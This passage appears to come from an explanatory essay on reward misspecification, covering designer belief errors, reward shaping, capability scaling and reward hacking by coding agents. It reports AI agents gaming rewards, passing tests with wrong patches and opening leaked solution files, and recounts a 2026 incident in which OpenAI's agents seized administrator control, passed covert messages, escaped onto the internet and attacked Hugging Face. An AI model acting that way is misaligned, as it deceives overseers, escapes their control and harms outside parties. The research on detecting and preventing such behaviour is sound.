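The clearest belief error in the table comes from an experiment in which a robot arm moved a small box around a tabletop. Ecarlat and colleagues used MAP-Elites, a form of digital evolution that collects many different solutions instead of the single best one. They wanted controllers that would move the box to as many places as possible. In the original experiment, the arm could grasp the box and throw it into a basket. The team then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close. Lehman and colleagues write that the natural expectation was for the arm to push the box around clumsily.

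Instead, the arm pushed the box towards its base, moved the closed gripper near the box and swept the gripper quickly across the table. The impact forced the fingers apart and left the box held firmly between them, so the arm could carry it to a wide range of positions.

The designer believed that hitting the box with a closed gripper could only push it, but the agent found a way to hit the box that left it in the gripper. The objective didn't penalize holding the box because holding it seemed impossible. This was a belief error, since the same objective would have produced pushing if the fingers really had been stuck. An experimenter who knew that a blow could open the fingers could easily have fixed the problem by clamping them shut.

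A false belief causes a misspecification only if the designer also rejects the result. Another team used MAP-Elites to collect fast gaits for a six-legged robot, one for each combination of how often each foot touched the ground. The team thought the robot could not walk without any foot touching the ground, but the algorithm found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This belief was as firm and as false as the one about the gripper, but the team wanted as many gaits as possible, and the 2018 collection classes the elbow walk as a valid solution.

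Krakovna's essay puts unwelcome surprises, such as the flipped brick, on a spectrum with welcome ones, such as Move 37, a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished experts and was pivotal to its win. The essay concedes that there is no objective way to tell the two apart. The designer's expectation set supplies a criterion, but an outsider can apply it only if the designer has said what they wanted.

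The collection also has a case of the opposite mistake, in which the designers thought the agent had an ability it lacked. In 1996, Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving controllers for a simulated arm without knowing that a change to the simulator had disabled its main motor. The arm still reached its targets by turning its elbow slowly one way and whipping it back so that the whole robot swung round. Evolution took five times as long as before, and the researchers discovered the fault when they watched the arm to find out why.

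### The boat race

OpenAI explicitly states the belief behind its reward in the racing game CoastRunners, which few accounts do, but the case is still hard to classify. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but does not directly reward progress. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20% more than human players.

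The assumption that the score would reflect finishing could mean several things. OpenAI may have believed that no loop on the course scored higher than racing, which would be a belief error about the environment. It may have known that targets reappear but doubted that a learning algorithm would find and time such a loop, which would be a belief error about the strength of optimisation. Or it may have accepted the game's built-in score as a good enough measure of racing without thinking about the course, which would be a value error because the reward left out what OpenAI cared about. OpenAI's report supports more than one of these readings. In it, OpenAI attributes the result to how the targets were laid out, but draws the lesson that designers often settle for imperfect proxies because they are easy to measure.

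Attributing a more specific belief to OpenAI doesn't settle the question either. Suppose OpenAI thought that targets never reappear. If that were true, circling the lagoon would have been pointless, but the boat would still have received reward only for hitting targets. A boat that hit every target and then drifted would have scored as much as one that hit every target and then finished quickly. The case may therefore involve both a false belief, which would explain the circling, and a value error, which would explain why the reward didn't favour finishing.

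If the average human player finished the race, a finishing bonus worth more than a fifth of the average human score would have made an ordinary run score higher than staying in the lagoon. The size of that bonus doesn't show whether the designer was sure that the score already favoured finishing or hadn't thought about it, since the designer would have left the bonus out in either case.

### Repairs that relied on another false belief

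A designer's response to a surprise can reveal more about the original belief than the surprise does. Charles Ofria wanted to study how well digital organisms withstood harmful mutations, so he tried to stop mutations from raising their replication rate. His system paused at every mutation, measured the mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them.

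Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment, so organisms could no longer use the inputs to recognize the test. They evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time. An organism that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then replicate faster outside it. The test still relied on the assumption that an organism that was slow in the test would be slow outside it. Ofria solved the problem without that assumption by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors.

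Peter Krcah had a similar experience when breeding simulated creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some grew into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by the height reached by the block that had started nearest the ground. Some creatures grew a long pole with a heavy head and toppled over, swinging the foot of the pole into the air and improving scores nearly tenfold.

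The designer of the Lego task made the same mistake nine years later. In both cases, the designer measured the height of a part that starts at the bottom, and the agent turned the whole object over. Krakovna lists one case under "pole vaulting" and the other under "Lego stacking", so a designer looking for assumptions to avoid would have to notice the connection on their own.

The 2026 incident at OpenAI followed the same course with far more capable agents. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software management system for over two months, first to pass messages and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI learned of this only when it caused a crash in early July. It revoked the access, patched the flaws and continued training. Within days the agents found a new way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they broke out onto the internet and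 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By then OpenAI understood the flaws it had patched, but it had not corrected its belief about how likely the agents were to find others.

### How much the cases can support

The collections show that designers have held false beliefs about agents as different as digital organisms and a robot arm. They also show that the mistake can be about the simulator, the evaluator or a disabled part, as well as the agent's own abilities. They can't show how much reward misspecification comes from false beliefs.

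Of the seven belief errors in the table, only those in the gripper and organisms cases are based on a stated expectation. The other five are plausible reconstructions, and another reader could reach different ones. Most records have no place to note what the designer expected. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, classifies the boat race by the entity that caused it, the timing and the intent. It lists the timing as post-deployment, although the agent was in training on an internal benchmark. *RH-Detect* (2026), which combines eleven data sets on reward hacking, sorts cases by behaviour, such as rewriting the grading code.

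The cause of a behaviour can also be lost when an entry is copied. The earlier copy of Krakovna's list quotes the text model's developers' explanation that a change to their code had reversed the sign of the reward. The later copy describes the model only as optimising for negative sentiment and gives the misspecified goal as maximising positive human feedback, so a reader could not tell that the entry describes a bug.

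Selection is a more serious problem, because the collections favour surprises. Lehman's team defines surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations and describes its 32 anecdotes as a "greatest hits" collection. But a designer who knowingly uses a crude proxy is not surprised when it fails, and so has no surprise to report. Choosing surprising cases therefore favours those where the designer's prediction was wrong, which overstates the share of failures that come from false beliefs. Publicity also affects the collections. A comment on *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that introduced Krakovna's list, reports that a burst of attention had brought in new submissions.

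The collections also can't show how often a designer's false belief leads to harm, since nobody knows how many reward functions rested on false beliefs that did none, perhaps because the agent was too weak to expose them. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites METR's finding that leading models hacked their rewards in 0.7% of runs on a general set of tasks and in over 30% on research engineering tasks. Yet a list of striking examples from either set might look much the same.

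Even these rates measure how often an agent games a task, not how often its designer was mistaken. They also may not hold in other settings. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two experiments on reward hacking, including the chess study, and finds a consistent but weak positive signal. It gives the chess study only cautionary marks for external validity, which is how well results generalise beyond the experiment.

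Finally, hindsight distorts the accounts. Lehman and colleagues warn that readers will find the outcomes more predictable than they were, and argue that experimenters are well placed to report their own surprise. That is reasonable, but experimenters are less well placed to report what they believed beforehand. Someone who never considered whether an arm could flip a brick may, after seeing it happen, sincerely remember having thought it impossible. Such errors grow more likely with time, and some of the accounts are old. Sims's creatures date from 1994, 24 years before the collection appeared, and one of the new accounts in the 2026 sequel recalls watching AlphaGo play ten years earlier.

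### What a better record would contain

Most of the missing information would be easy to collect before a run. The designer could write down what they expect the agent to do, what they think it can't do and how sure they are. If designers did this for every run, including those that went as expected, it would be possible to calculate how often they were wrong, and hindsight could not alter their predictions. The notes would also help with the hardest cases, in which the designer may have had no belief about the action. If the notes neither predict that the arm will flip the brick nor rule it out, the designer probably never considered it, rather than believing it impossible.

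An entry should also give the exact reward, since a fixed bonus above 3 cm and a reward for height need different explanations. It should say whether a weaker agent had already run under the same reward without trouble, because a trouble-free run would suggest that the designer had misjudged the strength of optimisation. It should also describe the repair and say whether it worked. Ofria's first repair failed, and the failure showed which belief his filter depended on.

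## Rewards tuned to one learner's limits

Designers also write rewards around what an agent can't do. If a delivery robot plans only two steps ahead, a +10 reward at the end of a six-step corridor has no effect on its first decision, so the designer might place small bonuses along the way. The designer adds these bonuses only because of a belief about how far ahead the robot plans, and they may do harm if that belief is false or if a different robot takes over the job.

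### The optimal reward problem

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto formalized this idea in 2009. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) reframed it as the question of which built-in rewards would lead to evolutionary success across environments.

The framework has two rewards. The objective reward measures what the designer wants, and the internal reward is what the agent maximises. They correspond to the true reward and the proxy, except that the designer now makes them differ on purpose. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) writes the problem as

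R\* ∈ argmax_R E[F(A_M(R))]

Here A_M(R) is the policy that a learning procedure A produces when trained on the reward R in the environment M. F is that policy's score on the designer's objective, and E is the average over randomness in training. The optimal reward R\* is the candidate with the highest average score. Because the formula includes the learner, two learners can have different optimal rewards for the same task. If A always found the best policy, the designer could use the objective itself as the reward.

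Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this with a simulated bird on a grid of three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. In one experiment, the bird can't see a worm until it is on the same square, and it doesn't remember where it has looked. It plans as if its current observation told it everything that matters.

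The internal reward had two parts, a payment for eating and a payment for variety. The variety payment was proportional to 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. An action it took one step ago earns nothing, and one it last took 100 steps ago earns 99% of the maximum. A search over the two weights settled on 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for variety. Each result below is an average over 200 trials of 200,000 steps:

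| Agent | Worms per step | Worms per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetful bird, rewarded only for eating | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Bird acting at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Forgetful bird, tuned reward | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Bird that keeps track of where it has looked | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The forgetful bird did far worse than chance when its reward was the designer's own objective, probably because it kept returning to the spot where it had found its first worm. Its model contained one example of a worm there and none anywhere else, but the next worm was in another corridor. The reward for variety made the bird leave that spot.

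In another experiment, the bird could see everything but planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The farthest worm required looking eight steps ahead. A tuned reward made no difference to a bird that didn't plan at all, since that bird acted at random under any reward. It also made no difference to a bird that planned eight or more steps ahead, because the plain objective already produced optimal behaviour. At depths in between, it helped a lot, in some cases as much as at least two extra steps of planning.

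### What the tuned reward assumes

The reward gives variety a weight of 0.989 and food a weight of 0.147, so variety counts almost seven times as much as food. These weights make little sense as a description of what the designer wants, and are reasonable only for a bird that can't remember where it has been.

Suppose the designer gives the same reward to the bird with a better memory. Even if it ate at its best rate, food would earn it only 0.1153 × 0.147, or about 0.017 per step, while variety can earn up to 0.989. It would give up some worms for any route that let it vary its actions a little more. Sorg and colleagues didn't test this, but they did move tuned rewards between two environments while keeping the same type of learner, whose model was wrong about part of each environment. With the best reward for the first environment, the bird ate 0.0782 worms per step in the second, close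 to the 0.0806 it ate with the reward tuned there. Both rewards rewarded the bird for avoiding places its model predicted badly. They transferred well, probably because the learner had the same weakness in both environments.

The plain objective also relies on a belief about the learner. A designer who rewards the forgetful bird only for eating overestimates it by assuming that it can search the corridors sensibly. This is a belief error by the informal test, because the reward would have worked if the bird had been as able as the designer thought. Mechergui and Sreedharan's formal definition doesn't count it as a misspecification, because the definition covers only the agent's optimal policies and the forgetful bird never finds one.

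### Bonuses that an agent can collect again and again

Adding rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping. Suppose the laboratory in the delivery example really is locked, and the designer pays a bonus of 3 each time the robot enters a checkpoint halfway along the corridor. Stepping off the checkpoint and back on takes two steps, which cost 2, and earns another 3. Each loop therefore makes a profit of 1. The last column of the table shows a corrected version of the bonus:

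| Behaviour | Original reward | Bonus of 3 per entry | Corrected bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver directly | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Loop once, then deliver | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Loop ten times, then deliver | −16 | 17 | −16 |

The simple bonus looks harmless with a robot that never turns back, but a robot that discovers the loop will repeat it until the episode ends. Exploration bonuses have a similar weakness. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes the "noisy TV problem", in which an agent rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states stays near a source of randomness and neglects its task.

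Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published the corrected form in 1999. As Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the last column of the table, the checkpoint has a potential of 3, every other square has 0, and there is no discounting. The robot gains 3 when it enters the checkpoint and loses 3 when it leaves, so a loop now lowers its return by 2 points, the total penalty for the steps.

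The same cancellation happens on any path. Over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted bonuses add up to

Σₜ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is 0 wherever an episode ends, the total is −Φ(s₀) for every policy. The bonus has then shifted all returns by the same amount, so the policies stay in the same order. The condition about endings matters, because a robot that runs out of time on the checkpoint would otherwise keep its 3 points.

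This argument holds regardless of how skilled the agent is or what its actions do, so a designer can be wrong about both and the bonus still won't give the agent a reason to change its goal. But the argument covers only faults in the bonus. If the laboratory door opens, the original reward favours the laboratory route by 8 to 4, and no choice of potentials changes that gap.

The bonus may also help the learner less than the designer hopes. Q-learning keeps an estimate of the future reward from each action in each state, and Wiewiora proved that potential-based shaping has the same effect on it as adding Φ(s) to its initial estimates. A good potential gives it better estimates to start from, but a bad one can make it very slow to reach the goal. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) studied policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. In *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function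 Optimization*, they proved that potential-based shaping leaves the average update of these methods unchanged and can make individual updates noisier. Their alternative learns how to blend the designer's bonus with the main reward and can compensate for biases in the learning algorithm, so the blended reward is fitted to that algorithm.

### When a bounded bonus still distracts the learner

A guarantee about optimal policies doesn't cover imperfect learners. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, automated the search for an internal reward in small grid worlds with keys and doors. The agent has four needs, which it relieves by seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping one, or operating a door or box. The drive is the total level of need, and the agent earns a bonus equal to any fall in it. These bonuses cancel along a path much as potentials do, so their total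 over an episode can't exceed the starting drive, which was 0.64 for the reward the search selected.

Metoyer then gave the agent a free action, absent during the search, that set all four needs to zero. Twenty agents trained with the action and twenty without it. Average success over training was 0.829 without the action and 0.136 with it, which is lower than agents achieved with the task reward alone. Before running the test, Metoyer had publicly registered a prediction that success would collapse.

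Pressing the button gives an immediate reward and removes the guidance. Once the need to pick something up is zero, picking up the key no longer earns a bonus, and under the selected reward the need doesn't increase again. In Metoyer's earlier study, agents with a hand-written reward stopped solving their task after learning to press a similar button, even though solving it was still the optimal policy.

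The designer in this test underestimates what the agent can do, because the search relied on an incomplete list of actions. The experiment doesn't show that a more skilled learner would have the same trouble. The agents with the button used the same learning algorithm as those without it, and a better algorithm might have learned to press the button once and then finish the task.

### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

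In practice, designers rarely use a formal search and instead adjust the reward by hand until the particular agent they are training does well. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. The team also studied how this affects the reward.

The test task, Hungry-Thirsty, is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The simplest correct reward gives 1 when the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise.

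Booth and colleagues trained four learning algorithms on 107 rewards that human experts had written for this task, and ranked the rewards by how well each algorithm did with them. The rankings had little in common. The six pairs of algorithms scored between −0.08 and 0.25 on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Each score averaged only ten training runs, so some of the disagreement may be noise. With one reward, the agent spent 232,055 of a million training steps not hungry when trained with the algorithm DDQN, but only 107 when trained with A2C. The team had chosen this reward because its gap was so large, and in 30 further runs the averages were closer, at about 139,000 and 15,000, though the difference was still statistically significant.

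Changing a setting within one algorithm had much the same effect. The team ranked 5,196 rewards for Q-learning under different learning rates and discount factors, and the correlations between the rankings were between 0.04 and 0.12. A designer could therefore keep the algorithm, change one setting and find that a different reward works best.

The 107 rewards came from a user study, in which the team had asked 30 people with expertise in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, to train the best agent they could in an hour. They chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings. Two results stand out:

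- Overfitting. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted. By the study's definition, this means that a reward they had tried and rejected did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms.
- Failure to encode the task. Of all 30 participants, 53% submitted a reward whose optimal policy was wrong in at least one layout of food and water.

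The first figure is weaker evidence than it looks because the team retrained with standard algorithms and settings instead of the participants' own. It shows that a final choice was poor for some learner, but not that it was good for the learner the participant had used. With DDQN, one participant's rejected reward scored 138,092 and the final choice scored 1,031.

The second figure reflects a different mistake. Most participants rated how good each of the four conditions seemed, without working out what an agent would do to collect those rewards repeatedly. One reward function gave 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −0.05 for being both. When food and water are in opposite corners, the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water. On the smaller grid the crossing takes nine steps, and the agent has only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of completing it without becoming thirsty. On every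 trip, the agent also ends up walking back thirsty at −0.05 per step, instead of earning 0.5 by staying at the water.

The participants knew the objective and the rules, so these failures are neither value errors nor mistakes about what the agent could do. They more likely come from not adding up the rewards than from a false belief that the agent judges each state on its own, because people trained in reinforcement learning know that the agent adds rewards up.

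In the study, 97% of participants shaped their rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from the simple reward. This is the clearest sign of a belief about the learner. For two of the four algorithms, the simple reward was the best of all 107. Some participants may have underestimated the algorithms. Others may reasonably have wanted faster learning, because the study paid a bonus for performance over all of training.

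### Automated reward design

Language models can now do the trial and error. In the systems that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares, a model writes several candidate rewards as code, an agent trains on each, and the model revises the code based on the results. In the standard set-up, one search trains 40 agents. The paper tested 30 possible improvements to the procedure, such as giving the model a longer history of earlier attempts, and only four clearly helped across tasks.

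This kind of search tries to solve the optimal reward problem for whichever learner it uses, so its results may be fitted to that learner. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured how far each round's best reward was from the one supplied with the benchmark, using a metric that ignores potential-based shaping. On ten robot-arm tasks, the rewards moved slightly further from the supplied ones over five rounds, and that distance barely predicted how well the agents performed. The improvement may therefore come from rewards that suit the learner better, though the supplied rewards are hand-made and can be wrong. Two scripted robots scored well on the supplied walking and crawling rewards by hopping backwards or rocking in place.

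Such rewards remain largely untested with other learners. The benchmark uses one learning algorithm for each group of tasks and doesn't train another on the winning rewards. The stated reason for using a modest algorithm on the robot-arm tasks is that a stronger one solves several of them "under almost any reasonable reward". On those tasks, a designer who underestimates the learner wastes effort on shaping but probably does no harm.

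Some evidence suggests that a reward can transfer if the search covers enough variety. Metoyer cites work by Zheng and colleagues in which rewards learned over many agents' lifetimes also helped other kinds of agents. Metoyer's own transfer test changed the task but not the learner. The selected reward beat three alternatives on a new task, but only 4 of 20 agents solved that task, compared with all 20 under a reward with hand-picked events for keys and doors. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead recalculates the reward as the learner's policy changes. This replaces a fixed guess about the learner with repeated observation, but it works only if the policy can be observed.

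### Overestimates and underestimates

A designer who overestimates the learner gives it a reward it can't learn from, and one who underestimates it adds help that it may exploit. Research on tuned rewards provides better evidence for the effect of overestimates. Sorg and colleagues showed this effect in five experiments with different limits, including short planning horizons, missing memory and inaccurate models. Several also tested an agent without the limit, making it clear that the limit caused the poor result.

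The case for underestimates rests on less direct evidence. The checkpoint loop's arithmetic holds for any agent that can repeat the loop, and Metoyer's experiment shows how much damage one overlooked action can do. The gripper and the other surprises in the case collections are mostly underestimates too, but the people who compiled those collections were looking for surprises. The evidence lacks an experiment that tunes a reward to a weak learner and then gives it to a clearly stronger one. Booth's team came closest to running one, but none of their four algorithms is simply a stronger version of another. Studies that hold a reward fixed while making the agent more capable come nearer to the question, though they don't first tune the reward to the weaker agent.

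The designer also discovers one mistake sooner than the other. If a bird eats only two worms in 200,000 steps, the problem is obvious. But a checkpoint bonus can pass every test with the robot it was written for, so the designer may not discover the loop until a later robot turns back to collect the bonus again.

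## What happens to a fixed reward as the agent gets stronger

The direct way to learn whether a reward will still work for a more capable agent is to keep the reward fixed and train increasingly capable agents on it. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, by Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt, was the first systematic study of this kind. The team trained each agent on a proxy reward, used the true reward only for measurement, and recorded how the agents' scores on both changed as capability rose.

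### Nine proxies in four simulated tasks

In the traffic task, the agent drives a few automated cars among simulated human drivers. In the COVID task, it tightens or relaxes social-distancing rules for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. The other two tasks are playing the Atari game Riverraid and giving insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The team wrote nine faulty proxies, using the three kinds of fault described earlier: wrong weights, the wrong measure for a concept, and too narrow a domain.

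| Task | Proxy | Fault | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? | Was there a sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed near the merge only | Domain | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalises harm to health too little | Weights | No | No |
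| COVID | Ignores political cost | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Survival with little shooting, instead of points | Measure | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of treatment cost | Measure | Yes | No |

The true reward fell under five of the nine proxies, suddenly in four of those cases. It fell under only one of the four proxies with wrong weights, but under three of the four that used the wrong measure. Nine cases are too few to rank the faults, but the pattern is plausible because the agent still has some reason to respect a concern that is underweighted.

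The team measured capability mainly by the size of the agent's neural network, counted in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Depending on the task, the largest network had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. Because a larger network does not always make a better agent, the team also varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations, each in one task. Increasing any of these tended to lower the true reward, though better observations lowered it only slightly.

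In the table, underweighting smooth movement in Riverraid did no harm as networks grew. But when the team trained an agent for longer on a proxy with the same fault, the true reward rose at first and then fell. So a reward that works under one kind of improvement in the agent can fail under another.

Pan and colleagues deliberately wrote the faults into the nine proxies, so those faults did not come from false beliefs about what the agent could do. But some Riverraid agents unexpectedly found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game kept running, which let them survive without shooting.

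### The car that stops merging

The clearest sudden shift came in the traffic task, where automated cars join a highway from a ramp. The designer wants short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly, while agents with larger networks stopped on the ramp and never merged. Average speed rose because the highway cars, which greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to make room. Average commute time also rose, because the passengers in the stopped cars were stuck.

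An example with invented numbers shows why the failure happens without warning. Suppose 20 cars are travelling along 3 kilometres of highway and one automated car is waiting to join them. If it never joins, its commute counts as 1,000 seconds, the length of the simulation.

| What the automated car does | Average speed (proxy) | Average commute (what the designer wants to reduce) |
|---|---|---|
| Merges clumsily, so all 21 cars travel at 25 m/s | 25.0 m/s | 120 s |
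| Merges smoothly, so all 21 cars travel at 28 m/s | 28.0 m/s | 107 s |
| Stops on the ramp while the others travel at 30 m/s | 28.6 m/s | 143 s |

As an agent progresses from a clumsy merge to a smooth one, average speed rises and commutes shorten. A designer who tests it at each stage has good reason to expect both trends to continue. The agent then learns to stop instead of merging, which raises the proxy, average speed, by only 0.6 m/s but adds 36 seconds to the average commute. Stopping scored higher than merging on the proxy from the start, but the tests could not reveal this because they measured only the behaviour that the weaker agent had found.

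A designer who assumes that an automated car will always merge makes a belief error. Among the policies that merge, the one with the fastest traffic also has the shortest commutes, so the proxy would have worked if the assumption had been true. It is less clear why the smaller networks did not stop on the ramp, since stopping is a very simple behavior. Pan and colleagues document the shift from merging to stopping as networks get larger, but they do not explain it.

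Checking the correlation between the proxy and the true reward may not help either. The team measured it over 30 runs of an agent, once in the first 1% of training and once when the proxy reward was highest. Agents often pursued the proxy at the expense of the true reward even though the two were clearly positively correlated. The correlation was lower in the trained agent, so an early check would have been too optimistic. The exception was average speed, which correlated negatively with the true reward, so a designer who could measure commute times might have noticed a problem there.

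In the insulin task, the true reward fell as the networks grew, but without a sudden shift. The larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin. At the study's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 units, but the larger networks' treatment still cost more overall. A patient worried about cost would call this a value error, because the proxy leaves out the price of insulin however capable the agent is.

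### Comparing a new agent with a trusted one

Since the true reward may be hard to observe in real use, Pan and colleagues tested whether a detector could spot the bad policies without it. The detector is given an unknown policy and a trusted one, usually a small network whose behaviour people have checked. It runs the unknown policy and measures how differently the trusted policy would have acted in the same situations. The detector's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen bad policy as more unusual than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing scores 50%.

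The results depended heavily on how the detector measured the difference. On the COVID task, one detector scored 88% and another 45%, which is worse than guessing. On the average-speed proxy, the three detectors scored 53%, 55% and 71%. Each detector fell below 60% on at least one of the five test sets, so a designer would have to choose the right one before knowing what the failure looked like. Each test set also had only 10 to 23 policies.

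Using a weaker agent as the standard has a more basic problem. A car that merges more smoothly than the trusted policy also acts differently from it, so distance from the trusted policy alone cannot distinguish an improvement from a failure. The trusted policy stands in for the designer's expectations, but it can represent only behaviour that a weaker agent can produce.

### Coding agents and the tests that reward them

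Pan's agents learned each task from scratch, but an agent built on a language model starts with broad skills. Its fixed reward often comes from a set of automated tests. In a typical coding environment, the agent reads a description of a software bug, submits a code change, or patch, and earns the reward if the tests pass. The builders assume that any patch the agent can write will pass only if it fixes the bug.

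In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked a language model to write patches that passed the tests without fixing the fault, then ran each patch alongside the correct fix to see whether they behaved differently. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, such a patch passed the tests in 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%). With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the same prompt and tests, the average over three runs was 57.8%, so the unchanged reward proved faulty in more than twice as many tasks.

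These rates are high partly because the attacker had instructions to cheat and could see the first 30 lines of the correct fix. Without those lines, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32.0% of tasks. A patch that behaves differently from the reference may also be a valid alternative. When Rajan counted only differences on inputs that the task description mentioned, the newer model's rate was still higher, at 21.8% compared with 8.2% for the older one.

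What agents do unprompted also differs from what tests permit. Rajan examined 873 patches that had passed their tests and gone into the training data of an open coding agent, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes, compared with 5.4% in a second public data set and 2.3% in a third. These wrong fixes earned reward by passing the tests, although nobody had asked for a cheat.

Graders can remain exploitable even after careful repair. Repairing or retiring 480 of the 731 coding tasks in SWE-bench Pro took 404 engineer-hours, yet Rajan's attacker still found a wrong patch that passed on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version. On a set of scientific tasks, by contrast, an agent with up to an hour per attempt failed to exploit any of the 61 graders it finished attacking.

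### What builders thought was out of reach

Builders also often leave grading files and notes about the data in the agent's workspace, falsely assuming that the agent will use only what the task mentions. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) kept this arrangement and gave 13 models multi-step jobs, such as processing data and analysing logs, that all had honest solutions. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

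Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data, tighter limits and stricter checks, but left the exploits unchanged. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, including from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the second increase is too small to be significant on its own. The median honest solution took 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the hard ones, which supports Thaman's explanation that models take shortcuts when honest work becomes long relative to the shortcut.

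Thaman corrected the builders' assumption by restricting access to files, protecting the grading process, checking each step explicitly and randomising intermediate results. Together these changes cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, a relative reduction of 87.7%. The most effective measure on its own cut the rate by 41.5%. The success rate fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the models had not needed the exploits to complete the tasks. Thaman expects such protections to become less effective as models find subtler exploits, and the benchmark counts only the kinds of exploit its rules can detect.

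Builders also assume that solutions and hidden tests stay hidden. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) simulated an accidental leak in 89 command-line tasks by placing both in a monitored folder that the agent could reach. The monitor records every access to these files, so nobody has to judge the agent's intentions. With no added instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol opened them in 34.5% of runs. A general warning to avoid unintended solutions reduced this to 15.9%, and telling the model not to open solution or test files reduced it to zero.

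Roth and colleagues regard the general warning as the realistic case, because a designer can't name a leak they don't know about. The question "Is that all you want?" fails for the same reason. The warning can also make the model more likely to open the files. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them in 47.7% of runs without the warning and 59.8% with it. It still opened them in 16.3% of runs when the prompt explicitly forbade reading the folder. The rates without a warning are harder to interpret, because they count any access to the files, even when the model openly reported what it had read.

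A short trial may miss this behaviour. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* adapts a method from *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), an earlier study of agents playing text-based games. Models in that study often needed several games to discover the planted exploit, but once they had used it, they almost always did so again.

Coding environments have a further weakness because a project's repository stores the history of changes along with the code. Builders usually copy the whole repository and reset it to a date before the bug was fixed, assuming that this hides the fix. If they do this carelessly, an agent can still recover the fix. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, closed this leak, blocked the network and gave nine models 20 difficult tasks. Nearly every model still looked for the answer in the history or elsewhere on the machine, mostly on the hardest tasks. The exception was Claude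 Opus 4.8. It had one flagged task, and Gui considers its searches there ordinary engineering.

Gui argues that the models learned this habit in training environments that leaked the answer. That is plausible, but the study did not train any models, so it can't confirm the cause. It also counts as cheating some searches of system folders that a programmer might make for honest reasons. Still, it shows that an agent can keep searching even when closing a leak keeps it from getting the answer, and the search may succeed in the next environment.

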